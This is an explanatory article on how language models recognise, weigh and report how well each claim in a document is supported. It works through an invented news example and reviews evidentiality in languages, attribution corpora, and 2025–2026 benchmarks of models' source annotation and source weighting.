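# Teaching language models to track how well each claim in a document is supported

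## What is the evidential grade of a claim, and why does one document hold several?

People increasingly ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize or answer questions about news stories, consultants' reports and folders of notes. These documents seldom rest on one kind of evidence. A single document may contain a measured statistic, a leak, a sales claim and a number with no stated source, and a careful reader believes them to different degrees. To do the same, a language model has to tell these claims apart, give them different weight and keep the difference visible in what it writes. Whether it can is partly a question about models and partly an older question about how texts show their evidence.

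The following article is invented, and so is the company in it:

> Unemployment among under-25s rose to 11.4%, the national statistics office said. A ministry official who asked not to be named said a hiring subsidy will end in January. Talvio, which sells scheduling software, says its product cuts staff turnover by 30%. About 40% of restaurants use such software.

A model might summarise it like this:

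> Youth unemployment is 11.4%, the hiring subsidy ends in January, and scheduling software, used by 40% of restaurants, cuts turnover by 30%.

The summary keeps all four claims but changes them slightly. It drops "about" and turns a claim about Talvio's product into one about scheduling software in general. More seriously, a reader can no longer tell how each claim is supported. A restaurant owner who saw only the summary might budget on the turnover figure as confidently as on the unemployment rate, unable to tell that the turnover figure came from the seller.

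| Claim | Backing in the article | Words that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Youth unemployment rose to 11.4% | An official statistic | "the national statistics office said" |
| 2. The hiring subsidy will end in January | One unnamed official | "A ministry official who asked not to be named said" |
| 3. Talvio's product cuts turnover by 30% | The seller's own word | "Talvio, which sells scheduling software, says" |
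| 4. About 40% of restaurants use such software | No source given | None |

The *evidential grade* of a claim is the kind and strength of backing that a document gives for it. Intelligence services and medical panels use formal scales for these grades, but ordinary prose conveys them only through its wording. Claim 3 is a *vendor claim*, one that an organisation makes about something it sells or otherwise gains from. The flat summary presents it as better supported than the article did, an error called *grade inflation*. *Grade deflation* is the opposite error. For example, "Youth unemployment has reportedly reached 11.4%" would make a published statistic sound like a rumour.

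A decent news story normally backs its claims with different kinds of sources. In *Teaching Media Sourcing Literacy Through Annotations*, a guide for journalism students, Vincent lists five types of source (named people, named organisations, documents, anonymous sources and unnamed groups of people) and expects any story to use at least one. *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) labels the sources in 3,226 sentences from English-language news. About 64% of the sources were named. Among those, people involved in the events, officials, experts, and documents or other news reports each made up roughly a fifth.

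One document can hold claims of several grades because different people are in a position to know different facts. A statistics office can measure last quarter's unemployment, but it cannot know what a ministry will do in January. A seller may be the only party with data on what its product does. So a model should not discard every claim that is less well supported than an official statistic. For an employer deciding when to hire, an unnamed official's remark about the ministry's plans may be the most useful sentence in the article.

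### What a grade does not measure

A claim can have a strong grade and still be false. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026), written for the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes early research that linked the survey behind the British employment figures to tax records. For the start of 2024, when the survey's sample had barely begun to recover from a low of about 14,000 households, the new method gave an employment rate 0.8 percentage points above the published one. McKeown and Ayoubkhani call the work a proof of concept, and ONS has not revised the official series. But the published rate may have been too low by about that much, even though it had about as strong a grade as a labour-market claim can get. A model that called it "the official figure" in 2024 would still have reported its grade correctly.

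True claims can have weak grades too. The Associated Press standards post *when is it ok to use anonymous sources* cites Watergate and Abu Ghraib as stories that anonymous sources exposed.

Grade also differs from the model's confidence. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, a study of how AI agents store notes, Kwon (2026) distinguishes the two by asking for the standing of the source, not the model's uncertainty. A model can be certain that the article contains the 30% figure and that Talvio supplied it, without knowing whether the software works. It can also be unsure whether a blurred scan reads 11.4% or 17.4%, even though the number is an official statistic either way. "I'm fairly confident that turnover falls by 30%" describes the model's confidence, but the reader needs to know how well the article supports the figure.

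The publication's reputation can't substitute for a claim's grade either, because it is the same for every sentence on the page. A system that scored outlets for reliability would give claims 1 to 4 the same score. Even one respected source publishes claims of different grades. ONS classed its labour-force survey figures as "official statistics in development" until 11 August 2026, when they became full official statistics. ONS's *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026), published later that month, still warns that the estimates are volatile, particularly for small groups such as NEET young people. "An official figure" is therefore a somewhat coarse label, though far better than none.

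### How a text shows its grade

English prose shows grades mainly through *attribution*, the words that assign a claim to a source. An attribution has three parts, which in claim 1 are the source ("the national statistics office"), the cue ("said"), and the content (the rise in unemployment).

A claim's grade depends very little on the cue and mostly on who the source is and how the text describes it. Claims 1, 2 and 3 all use a form of "say", but naming the source makes the unemployment figure more believable and the turnover figure less so. Without the phrase "which sells scheduling software", a reader could take Talvio for a research institute. Vincent calls such descriptions source justification, and they look like background that a summary can omit.

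A summary can just as easily distort the description of the official in claim 2. In Vincent's scheme, a claim from an unnamed spokesperson for a named organisation belongs to the organisation. The spokesperson is not an anonymous source, unlike a person who asked for anonymity. If a summary turned claim 2 into "the ministry said the subsidy will end in January", the claim would still have an attribution, but its grade would be inflated because the ministry has said nothing.

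A *hedge* is wording that marks a claim as less than certain. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) describe hedges as weakening the speaker's commitment to a claim. They distinguish attitudinal hedges such as "I think", which express a weak attitude, from evidential hedges such as "reportedly" or "perhaps", which point to evidence that people usually regard as unreliable. On this account, the "about" in claim 4 is not a hedge, because it makes the number vaguer but the writer fully commits to that vaguer number. Claim 4 is a *flat assertion*, a claim with neither attribution nor hedge.

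A flat assertion can mislead even if every word of it came from the article. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* gives the most useful explanation. He holds that a plain declarative sentence signals that the speaker knows its content, and that a hedge suspends this signal and so changes what a listener has good reason to believe. The flat summary sends the signal four times, including once for a remark by a single unidentified official. Philosophers disagree over whether the right standard is knowledge, reasonable belief, certainty or plain truth, but on most of these views a flat sentence presents its content as something the speaker vouches for, so a flat summary can still mislead.

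Van Elswyk also points out that speakers who hedge for strategic reasons deprive their listeners of grounds for a stronger belief. A model that put "reportedly" in front of every claim could not be accused of overstating the evidence, but it would leave readers unsure of a statistic they had good reason to accept.

### Languages that make speakers mark how they know

Many languages have a grammatical category for this sort of information, which linguists call *evidentiality*. *Speaking about knowledge* (Aikhenvald, 2023) defines it as the grammatical expression of how one knows what one is talking about. Its main example is Tariana, a language of north-west Brazil with five evidentials: visual, nonvisual (heard, smelt or felt), inferred from visible traces, assumed from reasoning or common knowledge, and reported. To say that the dog bit the man, a Tariana speaker must add a suffix showing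 whether they saw it, heard it, assumed it or learnt it from someone else (Aikhenvald, 2004). Tariana speakers carry this habit over into Portuguese, adding phrases such as "I saw" or "they recounted" about once a paragraph.

Aikhenvald puts evidentials in more than a quarter of the world's languages. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, finds them in 237 of 418 sampled languages. The gap is probably due in part to different definitions, since de Haan counts some modal verbs, such as Dutch *moeten*. Neither counts English as a language with evidentials. English speakers can say "reportedly", "I hear that" or "the alleged", but grammar doesn't require any of these. Kwon infers that when a language model shortens a text, such optional words are candidates for deletion in a way that compulsory evidentials are not.

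An evidential in every sentence would not necessarily preserve the grades, because evidentials record how the speaker came by the information. According to Aikhenvald, Tariana speakers use the assumed form when they retell something they have read, so a Tariana retelling of the Talvio article would presumably mark all four claims alike. The retelling could be grammatical without distinguishing the statistics office from the software company, since that distinction would depend on optional wording, as it does in English.

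Linguists also disagree about how far evidentials have to do with reliability. Aikhenvald insists that they have no direct connection with truth, and distinguishes them from *epistemic modality*, the marking of how certain a speaker is. In Shipibo-Konibo, a Panoan language, the reported form implies no doubt. Translating it into English as "they say" introduces doubt, which shows how hard it is in English to name a source without seeming to comment on it. In other languages, evidentials can also convey how certain the speaker is. The Estonian reported form, for example, suggests that the speaker does not vouch for the claim.

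Turkish speakers also seem to mix the type of evidence for a claim with its reliability. Turkish has two past-tense endings, *-DI* and *-mIş*, which grammars traditionally tie to direct and indirect evidence. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences in which the information always came from someone else. Only the trustworthiness of the source changed, for example from a municipal text alert to the lady next door. People used *-DI* in 48.5% of their answers and *-mIş* in 23.1% when the source was trustworthy, compared with 36.5% and 33.9% when it was not. Without being instructed to, these speakers adjusted their grammar to something quite close to an evidential grade.

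Karakaş and Şimşek gave a larger set of such sentences to ten open language models, most of them small. When filling the gap freely, two versions of Google's Gemma shifted in the same direction as people. One model shifted significantly the other way, and the rest showed no reliable effect or gave too few usable answers to tell. Results from models of that size are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, but they show that a model can produce fluent Turkish without a Turkish speaker's sensitivity to sources.

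### The claim with no source

For claims 1 to 3, a model can convey the grade by copying the article's words for it. Copying does not work for claim 4. Repeating "About 40% of restaurants use such software" word for word is faithful to the text, but the reader does not learn that the figure has no stated source. To report this grade, the model has to add a remark that the article lacks, such as "the article gives no source for this figure".

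The remark should say only that the article gives no source for the 40% figure. AP requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. In a story that follows this rule, a missing attribution means that the reporters established the fact themselves. In a careless story, it may mean nothing. The figure may also have come from Talvio, whose claim appears directly before it. AP tells reporters to repeat an attribution in later paragraphs unless the context makes the source perfectly clear, but not every writer does. Saying that the article gives no source is accurate in all these cases, while calling the figure unsupported or attributing it to Talvio would be a guess.

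Unsourced claims are common, which makes the problem harder. In the news sentences that Mor-Lan and colleagues labelled, factual statements without a source were nearly twice as common as those with one. A model that flagged them all would produce unreadable summaries, and many, such as the statement that January follows December, need no source. AP's word "disputable" seems the right test, and a round figure for how many restaurants have bought a kind of software is plainly disputable. But the model then has to judge which missing sources matter, and it can't do that from the wording of the sentence.

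### Recognising, weighing and reporting

Tracking these grades involves three abilities. *Recognising* is identifying a claim's grade, *weighing* is letting the grade affect a judgement, and *reporting* is showing the grade in the answer. Suppose the restaurant owner gives a model the whole article and asks whether to buy Talvio's software.

If the owner asked where the 30% came from, a model that fails at recognising might credit the statistics office. It could still have already copied "Talvio says" into a summary, because copying a phrase does not require understanding what it implies. Claim 4 is the better test because a model can't handle it by copying a phrase.

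A model can identify the more reliable source and still ignore reliability when choosing between claims. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models two conflicting sources along with a record of how often each had been right, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which source's claim it chose. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time and changed its choice whenever the records were swapped. A track record is a simpler cue than an evidential grade, but a model could fail in the same way with Talvio by correctly calling the 30% a vendor claim and then calculating the owner's savings as though the figure were settled.

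A failure of reporting is the hardest for the owner to notice. The model may recognise the sales claim, discount it and sensibly advise against buying, without mentioning that the 30% figure came from the seller. The owner then cannot check the reasoning behind the advice, and may well repeat the figure to others as fact.

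## Can models find who stands behind each claim?

Language models usually find the source of a claim when the sentence names one and uses a word such as "said". They do worse when the source is vague or the wording is unusual, and they are much worse at picking out the words that explain why a reporter relied on that source. The best evidence comes from a Santa Clara University benchmark and the FACTAPPEAL sentences, two sets of news text in which people marked the sources by hand. Both tests measure only how well models recognise sourcing, not how well they weigh it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and no results for late-2026 models seem to have appeared.

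### Marking sources by hand

Researchers were marking up sources in news text well before chatbots existed. One early collection, FactBank, covers about 9,500 events in 208 newswire documents. For each event, annotators judged how certain each source in the sentence was about it, and separately how certain the writer was. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *FactBank 1.0* describes whether an event counts as a fact as a matter of perspective. *Assessing the Factuality Degree of Events in Text*, by Saurí and Pustejovsky, describes De Facto, a program that makes these judgments automatically.

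In claim 2 of the example article, the ministry official is certain that the subsidy will end, while the writer only reports the remark without committing to it. FactBank's scheme would give claims 1 and 3 the same pair of values, because a statistics office and a software company can sound equally certain. Claim 4 has no source but the writer, who states it flatly, so under this scheme it would be the only claim that the writer fully vouches for. That seems right as an account of the language, but a restaurant owner who relied on it would put the most trust in the figure with no stated backing.

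Other researchers concentrated on hedges. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, research teams competed to find hedged statements in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. The example article has no hedges, so even a perfect hedge detector would treat all four of its claims alike.

The first large collection devoted to attribution itself was PARC 3.0. Pareti, in *PARC 3.0*, reports 19,712 attributions in articles from the Wall Street Journal, each divided into source, cue and content. Her counts show why attributions are hard to find automatically:

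- About 72% have no quotation marks around the content.
- The cues include 527 different verbs, 40% of which occur only once as a cue, so a fixed list of reporting verbs will miss some. Another 8% of cues aren't verbs at all.
- Only 40% of sources are proper names. Common nouns such as "analysts" make up 31%, and nearly 8% of attributions leave the source implicit, as "reportedly" does.
- About 9% run over more than one sentence.

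Attributions can also sit inside other attributions, as about one in five did in the articles that Pareti's annotators checked for this. Suppose claim 3 had read "Talvio says a university study found a 30% cut in turnover." A careless reader, or a model, might credit the university, although the article has only Talvio's word that the study exists and found this. Pareti notes that each extra layer puts the reader further from the original information, and that the bias and credibility of every source matter.

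Her extraction system, trained on the collection, found 65% of attributions with all three parts exactly right, and 78% of those it marked were correct. *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, by Newell, Margolin and Ruths, later introduced PolNeAR, a similar collection built from political coverage. Both collections mark where a source is mentioned but don't sort sources by kind, so "the national statistics office" and "Talvio, which sells scheduling software" get the same label.

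Newell, Schang and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Verifiability of Attributions in News Text*, went further and put attributions on a scale. They showed crowdworkers pairs of attributions from Pareti's collection and asked which would be easier to verify, meaning easier to check that the source really said it. About 140,000 such comparisons gave each of 2,100 attributions a score *v* between 0 and 1. The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking. In this model, the probability that a worker picks attribution 1 over attribution 2 is

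$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma (v_1 - v_2)}}$$

where σ is a constant that sets the scale. If two attributions have equal scores, workers should split evenly between them.

The sources on this scale range from fully obscured to named with credentials. "It is rumored" scored 0.32, while a department chairman quoted with his name, title and institute scored 0.96. A program given only whether the source was named and whether the words were a direct quotation predicted the scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. One given the detailed wording of the source, cue and content reached 0.95, so splitting sources into named and anonymous loses a good deal of what readers notice.

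Verifiability is not an evidential grade, though. Claim 3 would probably score well above the unnamed official's remark in claim 2, because anyone can call Talvio and ask whether it claims a 30% cut. But the call would confirm only that Talvio makes the claim, which was never in doubt, and the restaurant owner needs to know whether the software works.

### The Santa Clara benchmark

*LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) is the most direct test of language models on this task. Vincent also wrote the guide for journalism students that supplied the source types described earlier. The three researchers gave 13 models 43 professionally published news articles and asked them to list every sourced statement, along with the source's type, name, title and "source justification", the words that explain why the source is in the story.

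Trained students had already done the same job by hand, producing 645 annotations. Two students worked independently on 100 of these, and their agreement on every element was at least 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. So people trained in the scheme can apply it consistently.

The models received long written definitions, which the team had revised through 50 versions, and annotated each article at least three times. A program then compared the models' lists with the students'. It matched statements, titles and justifications by similarity of meaning but required the type of source to match exactly.

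| Model | Sourced statements found | Source type right, among those found | Found and type right (product) | Source justification right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 89% | 74% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking version | 80% | 90% | 72% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 88% | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 91% | 71% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 91% | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 92% | 70% | 50% |
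| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 67% | 41% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 73% | 89% | 65% | 44% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 73% | 93% | 68% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 93% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 60% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65% | 91% | 59% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 92% | 57% | 49% |

The models also gave the right name and title about 80% to 90% of the time. Vincent and colleagues treat 80% as a rough minimum for practical use. They say only two models reached it for finding statements, but their results show a third, the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 80.5%.

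The product column is mine to justify only if the type score covers just the statements that a model found.

That condition holds. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on 34 articles, divided the number of correct types by the number of statements found. The 2026 scores would also be impossible otherwise, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 62% of the statements, so it could not have got the type right for 92% of them.

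Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at finding sourced statements, has a combined rate of about 74% (0.837 × 0.886). Multiplying the two rates is approximate because the team averages its scores article by article, but the results are within about a point of the combined rates reported in the 2025 paper for all six models. The 43 articles contain 15 sourced statements on average, so even the best model would miss or mislabel about four per article.

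Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 found fewer statements than GPT-4.1, and Claude 4 Sonnet found fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The set-up also seems to matter a lot. Llama 3.1 405B found 53% of statements in the 2025 paper and 65% in the 2026 report, after the team revised its prompts and added articles. Improvement seems likely by late 2026, but these figures are a poor basis for guessing how well a model from then would do.

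### What the models missed

Models had little trouble with plain attributions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both copied out a sentence that credited a figure to the Sentencing Project with the words "according to". But GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all missed a sentence from the same article that began "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". Vincent and colleagues point to the unnamed group and the lack of quotation marks. An unusual verb can't be the problem, because the sentence uses "said". The same three models also missed a statement in which a university regent "stressed" that she was speaking only for herself. This miss matters for grades because a model could then present her personal view as the university's.

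The low scores for source justification need more careful interpretation. One article reported a complaint that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made in an email, and explained that the New York Times had seen the email. The students recorded this explanation, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all left the justification field empty. This is a serious omission, because an email that reporters have read is much stronger evidence than a rumour about what Altman thinks.

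Other answers marked wrong seem more reasonable. A man named King spoke about getting his vote back after a conviction. The students' justification for him was a passage about when he would first be able to vote, while GPT-4.1 gave his job at an AIDS charity and his having recently come off probation. GPT-4.1's answer was scored as wrong, but it explains quite well why a reporter would quote him. So the best score of 56% probably understates how often models find something useful about a source.

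It may understate the models' performance on claim 3 in particular. "Which sells scheduling software" is a source justification that sits beside the source's name, and models did better with justifications like this than with ones in another paragraph. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both correctly extracted the clause saying that the Sentencing Project "studies the issue and advocates for restoration of voting rights".

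The benchmark provides little evidence about how well models identify anonymous sources, which account for only 17 of the 645 annotations. A model could mislabel all of them and lose less than three percentage points on source type. According to the 2025 paper, anonymous sources are the most difficult type. With early prompts, when a leaked document quoted a named person, the models gave that person, not the leaker, as the source. Adding examples to the definitions helped.

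The label "Anonymous Source" also hides differences in how well claims are supported. An article about Altman's dismissal cited "two people familiar with the board's deliberations" for one claim and "three people who were on the call" for another. The second claim is better supported because it rests on more people, and they were present. In the 2025 tests, Llama 3.1 405B labelled both sources as anonymous but preserved this difference by copying their descriptions into its justifications.

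Another weakness is that the scoring doesn't penalize models for listing extra statements. The score for finding statements is the share of the students' statements that a model also listed, so it would not fall if the model wrongly credited an unsourced figure to a company. The benchmark therefore measures how often models overlook a source without measuring how often they invent one.

Vincent and colleagues say they ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the models answered without first working through the problem at length. This is hard to reconcile with their list, which includes two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all 13 models. The team planned to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 next.

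### Sorting sources by what they are in a position to know

The Santa Clara types mostly record whether a source is a person, an organisation or a document, and whether the article names it. The types in FACTAPPEAL come closer to evidential grades, because they depend on how the source knows. Mor-Lan and colleagues first separate sources with a direct connection to the events from those with only general expertise. The first group includes officials, other active participants, witnesses, and direct evidence such as a photograph from the scene. The second includes experts, expert documents and news reports. Annotators also mark whether the article names the source, and any words that give its role or credentials.

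Two annotators agreed well overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower for some types of source, and the sample for each type was tiny. For active participants, they marked only 21 words between them.

Mor-Lan and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models on the labelled sentences. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of marked words that were correct with the share of correct words that the model marked. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, had the best average across all 18 labels, at 0.73. RoBERTa, about 70 times smaller, reached 0.70, so model size may not have been the main obstacle.

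| Label | Annotator agreement (kappa) | F1 of Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact without appeal to a source | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Fact with appeal to a source | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Role or credentials of the source | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Official | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Direct evidence | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Expert document | 0.71, together with news reports | 0.68 |
| News report | 0.71, together with expert documents | 0.68 |
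| Expert | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Witness | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Active participant | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Even a small model can usually detect whether a sentence gives a source for its claim, but identifying the kind of source proved much harder. Most strikingly, the model often misclassified experts and witnesses, though the annotators hardly ever disagreed about them. These results come from a single training run on about 2,300 sentences, and a large current model with good instructions might do considerably better.

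The high score for facts without appeal is less reassuring than it looks, because the annotators labelled each sentence on its own. Suppose the example article had continued, "The rise was steepest in the south." A reader would assume that this too came from the statistics office, but the sentence itself names no source. Mor-Lan and colleagues acknowledge that labelling isolated sentences limits the context, and Pareti's counts suggest that attributions that run past one sentence are common enough to matter.

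Some sentences labeled as facts without appeal do name a speaker. For example, the annotators gave this label to a sentence in which Elon Musk says his Starship rocket will one day land on Mars, because the sentence reports his remark without using his authority to support a fact. So the share of claims in this dataset that lack a source must be somewhat smaller than the share labeled as facts without appeal.

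### The example article under both schemes

Applying the two sets of definitions to the example article gives these labels:

| Claim | Santa Clara | FACTAPPEAL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Youth unemployment rose to 11.4% | Named Organization | Fact with appeal, Expert or Official |
| 2. The hiring subsidy will end in January | Anonymous Source | Fact with appeal, unnamed Official |
| 3. Talvio's product cuts turnover by 30% | Named Organization, with "which sells scheduling software" as justification | Fact with appeal, Active Participant |
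| 4. About 40% of restaurants use such software | No row | Fact without appeal |

The Santa Clara scheme gives the unnamed official a different source type from the others, but gives the statistics office and the software seller the same one. A model could therefore get every source type right without showing that claim 1 has better backing than claim 3. Only the justification distinguishes the two claims, and the models scored worst on that element.

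Claim 4 gets no row because it has no stated source. But the Santa Clara instructions also say that a reporter may attribute one sentence to a source and then draw on the same source in the next sentences without naming it again. A model that followed this advice might add the 40% figure to Talvio's row. That would turn a figure of unknown origin into a vendor claim, and the scoring would not penalise the mistake.

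FACTAPPEAL handles claim 4 better, because an annotator has to mark it as a fact without appeal. It also separates claim 1 from claim 3, although neither fits its labels neatly. Its definition of an official includes the power to change the matter in question. A statistics office lacks that power, so "Expert" may suit claim 1 better. "Active Participant" is the nearest label for Talvio, but it covers anyone involved in the events, including a woman who told a newspaper about a text message from her mother.

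The rule that produced the Musk label also causes a problem for claim 3. One annotator might decide that the article uses Talvio's knowledge to support the 30% figure. Another might decide that it merely reports what Talvio says about itself, and label the claim a fact without appeal. Claims 3 and 4 would then have the same label, even though the article gives a source for only one of them.

### The missing label for vendor claims

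None of these schemes has a label for a source that gains if readers believe it. At most, a scheme records the words that reveal the interest, such as "which sells scheduling software", but not what those words imply. The Sentencing Project's figure is an example from a real article. Two models copied the clause that describes the group as an advocate for voting rights, and the benchmark gave them full credit. It did not test whether they could infer that an advocacy group might have a reason to choose a large number.

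A label for self-interest would have to describe a source together with a particular claim, much as FactBank's certainty values do, because a source's stake can vary from claim to claim. Talvio, for example, has a stake in what people believe about its software but probably none in the youth unemployment rate. Individuals can be interested parties too. The ministry official in claim 2 may oppose the subsidy cut and hope that publicity will stop it. FACTAPPEAL would need changes to support labels for source-claim pairs, because when a sentence has several sources and several claims, its annotations do not record which source goes with which claim.

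Annotators would also need rules for how much outside knowledge to use. An article may quote a professor without mentioning that she advises the company whose product she praises. Annotators who used only the text would label her an independent expert. If they could use anything they looked up, labeling would take longer and they would find it harder to agree. Text-only labels seem the better place to start for tracking evidential grades, since a grade is the backing that the document itself gives. A current model could probably spot Talvio's interest if asked directly, but these benchmarks don't measure how often it would notice without being asked.

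## Do models give weaker sources less weight?

Some language models discount a weaker source, while others identify it almost perfectly and then treat it like any other. A model's skill at recognising sources is therefore a poor guide to how it will weigh them. The main tests of weighing all date from 2026, and most set separate sources against each other. None uses a document like the example article, which contains an official statistic and a vendor claim that don't contradict each other, so the results are only indirectly relevant to evidential grades.

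### Swapping track records

The track-record experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the cleanest test of whether models give weaker sources less weight. It uses 500 invented scenarios. In one, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. According to the prompt, one observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and which location the evidence supports better. They then swap the two records and ask again.

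The *swap effect* is the resulting change in how often the model chooses one of the two answers, here called B:

$$\text{swap effect} = \Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{B's source has the better record}) - \Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{A's source has the better record})$$

A model that ignores track records scores 0, and one that always sides with the better record scores 100 percentage points. On the main set of 300 scenarios, the models scored as follows:

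| Model | Named the better source | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 48.8% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 99.2% | 0.7 |
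| InternVL3.5-14B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 75.8% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 87.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 99.5% | 0.0 |

The experiment also included two smaller Qwen models, but more than half of their answers were in an invalid format. Eight of the models in the table named the better source at least 98% of the time, yet their swap effects ranged from 0 to 100.

If the two locations start out equally likely and each observer keeps making mistakes at the old rate, the odds in favour of the better observer's answer are (7/8 × 4/8) ÷ (1/8 × 4/8), or seven to one. Someone who reasoned this way would always side with the observer who had the better track record, and would score 100. Zhang and colleagues don't count either answer as correct, though, and some reluctance to switch might be reasonable, because the two reports leave out part of the binder's label and the scenario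 also includes a trusted record of where the binder was that morning. But these details are a weak justification for a swap effect of zero across 300 scenarios, which means that the observers' track records had no overall influence on the choice.

GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 shows that it uses track records consistently, but not how much weight it gives them. When a model must pick one of two answers and little else separates them, even a slight preference for the source with the better record can decide every case.

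Near-perfect recognition of the better source may also reflect a limited understanding of the records. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.8-27B identified them as equal at most 3% of the time, while GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 did so at least 99% of the time. But misreading the records can't explain the small swap effects. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation for Qwen3.5-27B using only the scenarios in which the model had named the better source both before and after the swap, the effect was still 0.7 points.

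The settings may explain part of the gap, since the Qwen and InternVL models ran without step-by-step reasoning while the others ran with their providers' own settings. The table also doesn't rank the models' overall judgement. GPT-5.4 barely responded to track records, but its choices changed by 70 points depending on whether the reports rested on separate original evidence or on one shared record, while GPT-6 Sol's changed by less than one point.

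### Kinds of source, invented and real

Readers rarely know a source's track record, so they usually have to judge it by its type. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models do the same, using 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed on one value, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two values, first with no sources shown and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, named individual or social media user. Because the subjects and sources were all invented, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of either.

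The measure of *source preference* compares the two runs:

$$SP = P(\text{A} \mid \text{sources shown}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{no sources shown})$$

Here P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the value in table A. A positive result means that A's source adds more support than B's. Subtracting the run without sources removes any existing bias in the model toward one of the values. Schuster and colleagues averaged the result over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

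Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". This is mildly encouraging for claim 4, the restaurant figure that has no source. But the prompts included that label, whereas a reader of the article has to notice that the source is missing.

Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with named individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models gave more weight to both kinds of institution than to both kinds of individual. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend adopting this order as a rule, and point out that outside interests can capture institutions. The test did not include companies as sources, so it does not show where a seller such as Talvio would rank.

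The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' answers favored the same source as their choices had, but more strongly. In 38, the answers showed a significant preference for the other source. So a model's stated opinion of a source is only a rough guide to how it will treat the source's claims.

In tests with real news sites, models showed almost no sensitivity to reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a particular site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of existing ratings. The researchers calculated the rank correlation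 between a site's reliability and how far the model moved its answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always moved the answer further, and 0 would mean no relationship.

How far a site's figure moved the models' answers was only weakly correlated with the site's reliability (0.03 overall, and no more than 0.06 for any model) or its popularity (0.07 overall). When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the more reliable one moved the model further only 51% or 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger and newer models (the newest was GPT-5) were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

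In one study, 13 models preferred government agencies to social media users, while in another study, another 13 hardly distinguished good news sites from bad ones. One likely reason is that the sources in the first study differed more obviously. A reader can tell a civil registry from a random username without having heard of either, but telling a good news site from a bad one depends on knowing their reputations. The models in the second study had learned those reputations only moderately well, as their own reliability ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones.

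The questions also differed. Models could have no prior knowledge of invented people, but they could often answer a real question without the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues report that models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials, which limits how much the source can affect the results. The measures also differ in sensitivity. Source preference can detect a shift of a few percentage points in the probability of an answer, which is far too small to change what the model would normally write. Gemma 3 4B, for example, preferred government agencies to social media users by only 3.4 points.

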